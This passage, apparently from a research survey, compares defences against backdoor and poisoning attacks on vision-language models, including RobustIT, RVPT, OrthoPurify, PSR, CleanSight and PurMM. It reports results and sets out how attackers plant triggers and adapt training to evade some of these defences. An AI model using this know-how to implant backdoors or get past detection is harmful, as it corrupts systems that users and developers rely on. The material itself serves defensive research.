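A simple rule needs very little of that space. Suppose $r=1$, so the update is a column vector $u$ times a row vector $v^\top$. For an input $h$ to the layer, the change in output is

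$$BAh = (v^\top h)\,u.$$

If $v^\top h$ is 10 when the trigger is present and close to 0 otherwise, the layer adds a large multiple of $u$ only to triggered inputs. Training can set $u$ to push the model towards the attacker's answer. The same kind of update can work for a feature-collision attack if $v^\top h$ is large for embeddings of Trump and $u$ makes the name "Biden" more likely. The rank limits how many independent changes the layer can make, but not how strong each one is.

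Real backdoors seem to need somewhat more than one direction. *ProjLens* took the weight changes from the refusal backdoor and added only their largest components to a clean connector, which has two weight matrices. Adding one component per matrix did not produce the backdoor, but adding three per matrix produced it in 75.4% of tests. A LoRA adapter with a typical rank of 8 or 16 can easily represent three components per matrix.

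### The same patch under six training methods

*BackdoorVLM* provides the most useful comparison. It used the same patch trigger at a 5% poison rate and varied which parts of LLaVA-1.5 it trained. The table gives ASR for five attacker goals. In the "added phrase" attack, the model appends a fixed sentence to its answer, and in the "wrong picture" attack, it describes an image the attacker chose.

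| Weights trained | Refusal | Added phrase | Jailbreak | Swapped concept | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All parts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
| LoRA, language model and connector | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
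| LoRA, all parts | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.1% | 99.9% |

Freezing the encoder made the biggest difference to the wrong-picture attack, whose ASR was 59.5% with a frozen encoder and 98.4% when every part was trained. It made almost no difference to refusals or jailbreaks. LoRA gave no protection in the fairest comparison, where LoRA and full-parameter training were both applied to the language model and connector. Its ASR was higher for all five goals. The one low LoRA figure, 21.1%, is hard to interpret because that model also made the attacker's substitution 12.8% of the time without the trigger.

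Each setting has only one figure, and *BackdoorVLM* acknowledges that each training method needs its own tuning. A higher learning rate for LoRA, for example, could explain part of its higher ASR.

The table has no row for training the connector alone, but other experiments show that this can be enough to implant a backdoor. Besides the refusal backdoor, *ProjLens* reported an ASR of 98.30% for a colour patch that made the model append a phrase, 97.00% for an icon that made it describe a different picture, and 82.00% for an oil-painting style that triggered jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5's connector on 3,000 captioning examples and tested six attacks, which reached ASRs between 81.64% and 100%.

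Yang and colleagues also tested a patch attack and TrojVLM under several other training methods. Both attacks succeeded at least 99.8% of the time, whether training updated LoRA adapters, the connector alone, the encoder and connector together, or all 7.06 billion weights. However, the researchers gave the attacker control of the training and chose poison rates high enough to make the attacks strong. Because both attacks nearly always succeeded under all of these methods, the experiment cannot show which method would best resist a weaker attack.

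No published study seems to compare all these training methods with a few dozen poisons, where a difference would matter most. None seems to compare them on feature-collision poisons or poisoned preference pairs either.

### Low rank may help when poisons are scarce

Experiments on text models are more encouraging. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, on six classification tasks. They planted a backdoor by adding a short string of punctuation to some training texts and changing the labels of those texts. LoRA with rank 8 resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30% on some. Increasing the rank weakened this resistance.

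Their explanation concerns how well training can distinguish two inputs. In a simplified model of a very wide network, full fine-tuning depends on the similarity $h^\top h'$ between the representations of two examples. LoRA depends on

$$h^\top A^\top A h',$$

which compares them after $A$ has compressed each to $r$ numbers. If the trigger changes $h$ in a direction that $A$ discards, the triggered and clean versions look identical to the update. A small $r$ discards more directions.

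$A$ also changes during training and can learn to keep the trigger's direction, which weakens the theoretical argument. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real LoRA weights do not stay fixed as their theory assumes. Their experiments also used a learning rate ten times as high for low-rank LoRA as for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, so rank may not account for the whole difference.

Two other papers also found that backdoors were more effective at higher ranks. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measured an average ASR of 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, using 25 poisons. *Poison with Style* (2026) found the same pattern when attacking models that write code. A low rank may therefore raise the number of poisons an attacker needs, but any such advantage had disappeared at the 5% poison rate in *BackdoorVLM*.

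Low rank can also make random mistakes in the data more harmful. When Liang and colleagues flipped labels without any trigger, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. On one sentiment task, the damage grew sharply below rank 16. A defender who lowers the rank to resist backdoors could make the model less robust to ordinary labelling errors.

### RobustIT's two constraints

*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same restricted setting but changes how the remaining weights are trained. Its method, Robust Instruction Tuning (RobustIT), trains only the connector (which the paper calls an adapter) and the layers that convert words to and from vectors. It needs no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger.

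They argue that a backdoor depends on overfitting to a fixed trigger. Moving a patch, changing its colour or reordering the trigger words can make the attack fail at test time, while the meaning of an ordinary picture survives such changes. Input Diversity Regularization (IDR) uses this difference. It makes an altered copy of each image and text, then penalises the model for representing the copy differently from the original:

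$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|H(x)-H(A_v(x))\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_t\|E(t)-E(A_t(t))\|_2^2.$$

Here $H$ is the connector's output for image $x$, and $E$ is the embedding of text $t$. $A_v$ shifts the image's colours or flips the image horizontally, and $A_t$ drops words or replaces them with synonyms. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{it}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{imc}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{it}}$ is the usual instruction-tuning loss and $\alpha$ is 2 by default.

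The text part should weaken a trigger word, because deleting the word may change the embedding only slightly. The image part is less obviously effective. The usual loss still pairs the original trigger with the attacker's answer every time. A horizontal flip does not move a black square at the centre of the image, so it does not train the model to ignore the square.

The other constraint, Anomalous Activation Regularization (AAR), assumes that poisons produce unusually strong activations in some channels, which are the individual coordinates of the image features. It gives channel $d$ the score

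$$b_d = -\operatorname{mean}|X_d|,$$

where the mean runs over a training batch and all positions in the image. Strong channels therefore get low scores. A running average smooths the scores between batches,

$$g^t = \beta g^{t-1} + (1-\beta)b^t,$$

and AAR keeps the connector weights for the fraction $\gamma$ of channels with the highest averages, masking the rest. With four channels whose mean activations are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0, and $\gamma=0.5$, it keeps the first two.

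### Seven attacks on a small VLM

Xun and colleagues tested RobustIT on Otter, a VLM with a frozen CLIP encoder and a language model of about one billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on MIMIC-IT, a collection of 2.8 million examples, 1% of which they poisoned, and tested its captions on Flickr30k and COCO. The table compares ordinary training with RobustIT.

| Attack | Flickr30k ASR | Flickr30k CIDEr | COCO ASR |
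|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.2% → 0.2% | 36.1 → 54.1 | 1.2% → 1.0% |
| BadNet (patch) | 13.9% → 0.0% | 35.9 → 38.2 | 15.6% → 0.9% |
| SIG (sine wave) | 26.7% → 0.0% | 36.7 → 39.4 | 32.3% → 0.9% |
| Blended | 90.6% → 0.8% | 34.5 → 38.7 | 95.4% → 0.9% |
| SSBA (hidden pattern) | 84.8% → 0.0% | 20.2 → 35.4 | 81.4% → 0.9% |
| FTrojan (frequency change) | 60.9% → 0.1% | 34.8 → 39.4 | 60.5% → 1.1% |
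| TrojVQA (image and text triggers) | 99.0% → 0.1% | 37.4 → 38.3 | 98.6% → 0.92% |
| VL-Trojan (image and text triggers) | 97.2% → 3.4% | 38.9 → 41.3 | 99.1% → 0.44% |

The COCO figures are about as low as those for an unpoisoned model, so the backdoors have no measurable effect there. The patch and sine-wave rows are weaker evidence than the others because those attacks rarely worked even without a defence.

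RobustIT also improved the caption score in every row. Oddly, the improvement was 18 points on clean data but only 1 to 5 points under six of the seven attacks. With ordinary training, most attacks barely changed the score, so poisoning 1% of the data removed much of RobustIT's advantage in captioning. Xun and colleagues do not explain why, but CIDEr's sensitivity to style may be part of the reason.

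### Which part does the work

Xun and colleagues tested the two constraints separately against VL-Trojan on COCO:

| Training | ASR | CIDEr | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.92% | 69.2 | 1,206 s |
| AAR only | 7.96% | 74.8 | 1,203 s |
| IDR only | 3.28% | 67.1 | 1,359 s |
| Both | 0.58% | 74.4 | 1,373 s |

Using both added about 14% to the training time, much less than the second training run that BYE and TCAP need. Judging by the absolute times, the run was probably far smaller than three passes through 2.8 million examples. The undefended ASR and caption score also differ from those in the main experiment, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

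The formula for AAR can miss channels that respond to a trigger. Xun and colleagues define $X$ as the output of the frozen encoder, which poisoning cannot change, and poisoned samples are too rare to have much effect on the averages. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 on triggered images and 0 on all others. At a 1% poison rate, its mean is 0.1, so AAR would rank it among the least active channels and keep it. AAR instead masks channels that respond strongly to ordinary images.

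Another ablation also suggests that masking half the channels may matter more than choosing the right half. Xun and colleagues measured an ASR of 6.98% at $\beta=0.9$ and 7.96% at $\beta=1$, even though at $\beta=1$ the running average never changes from its starting value, so the mask does not respond to new activations. An experiment with a random mask would test this and show whether AAR is just another way of reducing the model's capacity.

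*ProjLens* also casts doubt on trigger-specific activations. It compared how strongly and how often each neuron in a backdoored connector responded to clean and triggered images, and found almost identical distributions. The comparison covered only one backdoor, in a different VLM with a different connector, so sharp activations could still occur in Otter.

The results are also fairly sensitive to the settings. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0 cut the ASR from 24.58% to 1.10%, but the caption score dropped to 61.0. The full method was steadier, with an ASR between 0.58% and 2.30% across the tested values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

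### Poisons without a fixed trigger

An attacker can vary the trigger. The icon in the *ProjLens* experiment appeared at random positions and still had an ASR of 97.00%. An attacker who expected RobustIT could vary the trigger's position and colour across the poisoned samples, so that the model would learn a version that survives IDR's changes. The main experiments of Xun and colleagues do not include an attacker who prepares for the defence.

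Feature collision has no trigger. The encoder gives a Shadowcast poison nearly the same embedding as an ordinary photograph of Trump, so no channel should respond unusually. If the collision survives a flip and a colour shift, IDR has nothing to correct, and the model still learns to call Trump Biden. If those changes break the collision, the altered copy's embedding moves back towards Biden's. IDR then trains the connector to produce the same output for a Trump-like embedding and a Biden-like one, which could make the model confuse the two people.

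Even so, RobustIT cut Shadowcast's success rate by 89.5 points in the TraceGuard comparison. The premise about overfitting to triggers cannot explain that result. Masking channels could have removed some of the detail needed to tie a name to a face, or the constraints could have slowed all learning. Measuring how well the model learns the names of new, correctly labelled people would help show whether RobustIT blocks the attack or just makes any name harder to learn.

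RobustIT has no reported success against preference poisoning, not even an unexplained one. It adds its constraints to the instruction-tuning loss, and nobody seems to have combined them with DPO.

### Repulsive prompts for a backdoored CLIP model

A developer can change what a backdoored encoder represents while keeping its weights frozen. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) do this for CLIP models in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*. Their method, Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT), adds trainable vectors, called prompts, to the inputs of the encoder's later layers. For the smallest encoder they tested, it trains about 340,000 parameters, or 0.27% of CLIP's size.

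RVPT needs a few labelled clean images and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{L-D}\sum_{i}\sum_{d=D+1}^{L}\cos(c_i^d,\sigma_i^d).$$

The first term rewards correct classification. In the second, $c_i^d$ is the summary vector for image $i$ at layer $d$ with the prompts, and $\sigma_i^d$ is the same vector without them. The encoder has $L$ layers, and the prompts start after layer $D$. Lowering the cosine pushes the new features away from the old ones, so the encoder should keep only what it needs to classify the images. A trigger does not help classify them, and the encoder should learn to ignore it.

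Zhang and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-text pairs and then applied each defence to the resulting CLIP model. RVPT used 16 clean images per ImageNet class, while CleanCLIP retrained the whole model on 250,000 clean pairs. The BadCLIP attack optimises its trigger specifically for CLIP. The table gives ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | Patch | Blended | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
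| None | 82.69% (63.04%) | 98.52% (62.64%) | 99.83% (61.33%) |
| CleanCLIP | 23.79% (57.91%) | 0.25% (57.69%) | 89.70% (57.55%) |
| Frozen encoder, new linear classifier | 3.05% (59.64%) | 5.52% (59.69%) | 99.70% (59.33%) |
| RVPT | 0.05% (62.76%) | 0.02% (62.36%) | 2.76% (61.81%) |

A small trained layer is an unreliable defence. The linear classifier stopped the patch and blended attacks but had no effect on BadCLIP. Prompts trained without the repelling term also left BadCLIP's ASR at 98.14%, so training few parameters does not explain why RVPT worked.

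RVPT's benefit can carry over to a VLM. Zhang and colleagues built a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on a backdoored CLIP encoder. The attacker's word appeared in 95.12% of captions for triggered images before RVPT and in none afterward. However, captions for clean images got worse. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference captions, fell from 6.22 to 4.51, while a model that never had the backdoor scored 7.65. This may be because describing a scene relies on features that aren't needed to name an object.

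RVPT repairs an encoder and does not clean the data used to fine-tune a VLM, so it would not stop the language model from learning a new backdoor. There is also little reason to expect it to protect against feature collision. When Zhang and colleagues altered test images by up to 8/255 per colour value, the same limit Shadowcast uses, accuracy was 4.10% with RVPT and 4.37% without it. If the prompts were kept private, a Shadowcast attacker would not have an exact copy of the encoder, but nobody seems to have tested whether the poisons would still transfer.

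## Removing a backdoor after the model has been fine-tuned

A developer may discover after fine-tuning that a filter missed some poisons, or may download a fine-tuned model whose training data is unpublished. If the original model is public, the developer can go back to it, but loses what the fine-tuning taught. The developer can instead continue training on clean data, but this is unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tried it on LLaVA-1.5 captioning models, a blended backdoor disappeared, but a patch backdoor still worked 99.36% of the time. On one Qwen3-VL model, the same approach removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 80.43% to 0.20%.

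Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR; Liu and colleagues, September 2026) and OrthoPurify (Yang and colleagues, October 2026) edit the weights more selectively. CleanSight and the method in *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) leave the weights alone and intervene in each query. Zhang and colleagues compared CleanSight with the purifiers SampDetox and ZIP.

| Method | Pretrained weights | Clean examples | Access to the suspect model | Extra computation |
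|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrthoPurify | Needed | 64 | Weights | About 46 seconds, once |
| PSR | Needed | 256 | Weights and gradients | 1,000 rounds of optimisation, once |
| CleanSight | Not needed | 200 | Attention | 50% more time per query |
| PurMM | Not needed | None | Attention and image vectors | 219% more time per query |

OrthoPurify, PSR and CleanSight share two co-authors, Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng, and their experiments use the same six attacks and target phrase. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

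### How OrthoPurify finds hijacked directions

OrthoPurify examines the weight update, $\Delta W = W_{\text{bd}} - W_{\text{pre}}$, which is the difference between a suspect weight matrix and its pretrained version. Singular value decomposition writes this update as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each piece responds to one input pattern $v_i$ and adds a multiple of $u_i$ to the layer's output, much like a rank-1 LoRA update, and $\sigma_i$ sets the piece's strength. OrthoPurify keeps the ten strongest patterns.

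The defender also needs to know which patterns clean fine-tuning would have produced. Training the pretrained model on clean examples for eight steps is enough to find them, because the main directions settle long before the model performs well on the task. Even after two steps, the suspicious directions identified using this run had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those identified using a fully trained clean model.

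If $V_{\text{bd}}$ holds the ten patterns from the suspect model and $V_{\text{pb}}$ the ten from the short clean run, a second decomposition compares them:

$$V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{pb}} = P\,\text{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top.$$

An angle $\theta_i$ near zero means that both updates respond to almost the same pattern, while one near 90° means that the suspect model responds to a pattern the clean run hardly uses. When Yang and colleagues compared the top five directions in LLaVA-1.5, most angles were below 30°, but under each of six attacks one exceeded 70°. They also found that the strengths $\sigma_i$ were nearly the same with and without poisoning, and concluded that a backdoor takes over a few directions that would otherwise have served the task. They call these directions hijacked.

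OrthoPurify collects every direction with an angle above 50° in a matrix $D$ and computes

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W DD^\top = W_{\text{pre}} + \Delta W(I - DD^\top).$$

Suppose an input contains 3 units of an ordinary pattern and 10 units of a hijacked one. The fine-tuned update now acts only on the 3 units, and the pretrained weights alone handle the other 10.

### Removing those directions or keeping only them

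Yang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B models whose connectors had learned to caption photographs. The backdoor worked on 81.64% to 100% of triggered images, depending on the attack. Removing the hijacked directions brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for all six attacks. Keeping only those directions from the update gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also seems to depend on directions that serve the ordinary task.

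A control experiment tested whether it matters which directions are removed. For the patch trigger, OrthoPurify removed three directions, which held 3.4% of the update's squared size. Removing three random directions from the same ten-dimensional space left an average ASR of 70.7%, with large differences between draws. Removing the three that agreed best with clean training left an ASR of 83.79% and lowered the caption score from 121.48 to 112.67, whereas OrthoPurify raised it to 125.85. The choice mattered less for two fainter triggers, the slight warping and an invisible pattern that differs from image to image. Removing the directions that agreed best with clean training also stopped those attacks, but it lowered the caption score by about 11 points each time.

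The attack success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations of two VLMs, two tasks and six attacks. Each rate was measured on 512 test images, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. Clean performance usually rose or fell by only a few points. The largest drop was in LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 after the VLOOD attack, from 70.18% to 61.39%.

OrthoPurify also worked when the attacker had trained more than the connector. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with caption scores in brackets.

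| Weights the attacker trained | Patch | TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100% → 0% (124.37 → 123.52) | 100% → 1.56% (124.49 → 124.36) |
| Encoder and connector | 100% → 0% (125.73 → 131.45) | 100% → 0% (122.87 → 120.79) |
| Full model | 100% → 0% (131.23 → 133.40) | 100% → 0% (128.45 → 134.47) |

For BadVision, which plants the backdoor in the encoder alone, the attack success rate fell from 96.88% to 6.84%. The model also gave the attacker's answer on 2.73% of clean images, so the trigger accounts for only part of the 6.84%.

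### Clean models and contaminated references

OrthoPurify finds directions to remove even in a clean model, so finding them does not show that a model has a backdoor. Removing them from clean models slightly raised the score in three of four tests but lowered LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 71.03% to 66.93%. A mismatched reference can also reduce performance. When the clean examples came from Flickr30k instead of COCO, the caption score fell by almost ten points, although the patch attack still failed every time.

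The reference examples have to be clean. If a defender drew 64 examples at random from a dataset with 10% poisons, about six would be poisoned, and the chance of drawing none is roughly 0.1%. The reference might then learn the trigger too, and the hijacked directions would look normal. Yang and colleagues do not test this, and a defender who no longer has the training data will probably have to collect new examples and check them by hand.

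### An attacker who keeps the angles small

An attacker who controls the training can penalise changes outside the directions that clean training would use:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\|\Delta W(I - V_{\text{pb}}V_{\text{pb}}^\top)\|_F^2.$$

The penalty defeated OrthoPurify at its default setting. With $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.27, the patch backdoor still worked on 91% to 96% of triggered images after purification. Lowering the cutoff from 50° to 30° reduced this to at most 25.0%, and lowering it to 20° reduced it to zero. With $\lambda$ at 0.28 or above, the backdoor barely worked even without a defence.

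Yang and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable trade-off for the attacker. But the defender does not know the trigger, so they cannot measure the ASR while adjusting the cutoff. Yang and colleagues advise using the lowest cutoff that preserves clean performance, which would have worked here. This could reduce caption quality, though, since the 20° cutoff lowered the caption score by as much as 8.5 points compared with the undefended model. They also tested an attacker who weakens the ten strongest directions to try to push the backdoor into weaker ones. That attack kept an ASR of at most 7.6%.

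The experiments do not include an attacker who only supplies data and so cannot change the training loss.

### Resetting the most sensitive channels

PSR came from an observation about LLaVA's connector. Liu and colleagues multiplied the connector's weights by factors close to 1, chosen to increase the error on clean examples as much as possible. Changes of the same size harmed connectors with a backdoor more than a clean one, an effect they call projection fragility. The comparison used 64 examples for each of two tasks, three attacks and only one cleanly trained model, so it gives little evidence of how much clean models vary.

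PSR looks for the output channels responsible, each of which has its own row of the weight matrix and its own bias value. PSR temporarily replaces the output $u_i$ with $u_i\theta_i(1+\delta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 and $\delta_i$ is a perturbation of at most 1.6%. It first finds perturbations $\delta^*$ that increase the loss on clean data, then adjusts the scores to minimise

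$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta,\delta^*) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta,0) + 0.006\sum_i \theta_i.$$

The last term pushes all the scores down, while the loss on unperturbed examples keeps the scores high for channels that the task needs. Channels that make the model vulnerable to perturbation should end up with low scores. After repeating both steps 1,000 times, PSR resets the 30% of channels with the lowest scores in each layer to their pretrained values and leaves the others unchanged.

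Across two VLMs, two tasks and six attacks, this reduced the ASR from over 90% to at most 1.70%. Caption scores fell by no more than 4.7 points. Question-answering accuracy fell by no more than two points, except in a LLaVA model that the VLOOD attack had already damaged, where it fell from 41.60% to 26.57%.

Much of this benefit doesn't depend on which channels are reset. Liu and colleagues also tried resetting the same number of channels, chosen either at random or by largest weight. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR across the six attacks.

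| Model and task | Random channels | Largest weights | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 0.66–34.08% | 0.08–9.90% | 0.00–1.60% |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 0.24–52.96% | 0.00–8.92% | 0.08–1.40% |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 16.40–67.82% | 15.82–45.24% | 0.00–1.70% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 4.02–13.12% | 8.42–18.70% | 0.00–0.62% |

For LLaVA, picking the largest weights worked nearly as well as PSR and needs no clean data or optimisation. PSR's scores were much more useful for Qwen3-VL, whose connector has several modules that feed image information into the language model at different depths.

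In tests on Qwen3-VL captions, raising the share of channels reset from 10% to 50% steadily lowered both the ASR and the caption score. Resetting every channel removed the backdoor completely but left a caption score of 68.84, compared with 123 to 126 at the default 30%. Setting the chosen channels to zero instead of their pretrained values also stopped the attacks, but scored 8 to 26 points lower than PSR. Repairing only one of the two groups of layers left an ASR of at least 31%, so the backdoor was spread over both.

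PSR held up better than OrthoPurify's default setting against attackers who knew the method. The most thorough attackers simulated PSR's scoring and resetting during training so that the backdoor would survive them. PSR still reduced the ASR to at most 2.94% across four triggers and three kinds of attacker preparation. These tests covered only Qwen3-VL captions, and Liu and colleagues did not evaluate backdoors outside the connector. A trigger phrase in the user's question never passes through the connector, so resetting the connector would probably leave such a backdoor in place.

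### Two repairs for text models

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a text-only language model can correspond to a single direction, but that this direction correlates with the ones the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Deleting it directly made the models less safe. The paper's method, NEEDLE, edits the weights while preserving the part related to refusals, but it needs information about the trigger. Yang and colleagues measured captioning, question answering and image classification, so a similar loss of refusals could have gone unnoticed in their purified VLMs.

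Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, repair individual attention heads. They found that a trigger makes many heads distribute their attention in almost the same way. Their method trains the suspicious heads to imitate the average of the safe ones, then fine-tunes on a few clean examples, with a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads. On a BERT sentiment classifier, imitation alone lowered the ASR from 99.67% to 18.36%, and the fine-tuning mainly restored accuracy.

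The full method left an ASR of about 9% to 30% across BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral, well above the VLM results for OrthoPurify and PSR. It also needs an input that contains the trigger. Jin and colleagues propose waiting until a user's input makes the heads unusually similar, then using that input for the repair. By then, the attack may already have worked once.

### Suppressing image tokens in each query

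CleanSight and PurMM use the attention collapse that BYE looks for in training data, but they look for it while the model is answering. CleanSight computes, for head $h$ in layer $l$,

$$S^{l,h} = \frac{\text{attention to image tokens}}{\text{attention to question tokens}}.$$

In LLaVA-1.5, CleanSight uses layers 10 to 12, around the point where image information begins to influence the text. It subtracts the average for clean examples from each ratio, divides by the standard deviation, and combines the results into one distance. If the distance exceeds the 99th percentile for clean examples, CleanSight blocks later layers from attending to any image token that received more than 0.0001 of any head's attention.

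That threshold is very low. If a head gave the image 10% of its attention, spread evenly over LLaVA's 576 tokens, each token would receive about 0.00017 and CleanSight would remove them all. Flagged inputs therefore probably lose much of the image, though the earlier layers have already passed some of its content to the text. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every input, flagged or not, accuracy on clean VQAv2 questions fell from about 63% to 52% for one model. Most users avoid this loss of accuracy because CleanSight normally prunes only the inputs its detector flags. The detector wrongly flagged 0% to 8% of clean inputs in the tests where this figure was reported.

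CleanSight reduced the ASR to 4.74% or less across four datasets and six attacks. Clean performance usually changed little, but the caption score on Flickr8k fell from 104.16 to 85.91 for the model with the VLOOD backdoor. CleanSight also reduced the ASR to 0% on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Most of these models were trained on data that was half poisoned, but the defence also worked at a 1% poison rate. With about 30 of 3,000 examples poisoned, the patch attack succeeded 100% of the time without CleanSight and never with it. Patch attacks failed at about this poison rate in *BackdoorVLM*, but this result shows that they do not fail in every training setup.

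PurMM has no detector and purifies every query. In each layer, it groups the image tokens by how much attention they receive and marks the group that receives the most. It then zeroes the vectors of only those marked tokens that lie in or next to an area marked in the deeper half of the model, and generates the answer again. Jiang and colleagues tested it against the central black square trigger on models fine-tuned using LoRA with 10% poisoned data. The table gives ASR without and with PurMM, with clean performance in brackets.

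| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 99.55% → 0.84% (87.26 → 84.63) | 97.47% → 8.53% (97.92 → 90.33) |
| IconQA | 84.40% → 4.04% (82.30 → 80.07) | 93.07% → 31.52% (97.21 → 93.94) |
| Flickr30k | 83.00% → 5.40% (71.23 → 66.22) | 85.50% → 27.30% (47.84 → 46.19) |

After purification, LLaVA answered 83.94% of the triggered ScienceQA questions correctly, close to its accuracy on clean questions. The InternVL results are much weaker. On Flickr30k, the image purifier DiffPure left a lower attack success rate, 22.40%, but also reduced the caption score to 35.10.

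Yang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, running CleanSight and PurMM on the same LLaVA models. Both methods stopped the patch attack completely. Against TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise correct caption, the attack success rate was 11.7% with CleanSight and 50.0% with PurMM. Generating a caption took 1.47 seconds without a defense, 2.20 seconds with CleanSight and 4.69 seconds with PurMM. OrthoPurify repairs the model once, so it takes less total time than CleanSight after 68 queries and less than PurMM after 16. CleanSight and PurMM are still useful when the original version of the model is not public.

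The adaptive tests differed in strength. Jiang and colleagues only tested placing two or three triggers in the same image, and the ASR stayed below 4%. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker train the backdoor with penalties for an unusual attention ratio or overall distance, or for uneven attention within the image. At most 7.4% of these attacks got through. CleanSight still detected at least 92% of the triggered inputs, so the penalties mostly failed to hide the attention shift. A stronger penalty might hide it better but could also weaken the backdoor.

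### Models poisoned without a trigger

The experiments on these four methods did not include Shadowcast or poisoned preference pairs. CleanSight and PurMM seem unsuited to both, because the model gives the harmful answer to an ordinary photograph, which has no trigger tokens to suppress. EntropyScan found unusual attention in Shadowcast models by comparing them with the original model. CleanSight takes its baseline from the suspect model itself, so that baseline would include any change that affected all photographs.

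Editing the weights has a better chance, since OrthoPurify and PSR do not need to see a trigger. But learning to call Trump "Joe Biden" may change the weights in much the same way as learning any new name. If the 64 clean examples contained no new names, OrthoPurify might treat every newly learned name as hijacked and remove the correct ones too. RobustIT's unexplained success against Shadowcast raises the same doubt. A useful test would mix Shadowcast poisons with correctly labelled photographs of other unfamiliar people, then count how many of the correct names remain after the repair.

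If the poison is in the preference data, the defender would need the weights from just before DPO and clean preference pairs to train the reference. Training the reference on ordinary captions would use a different loss, so the angles might reflect the difference in training method more than the attack.
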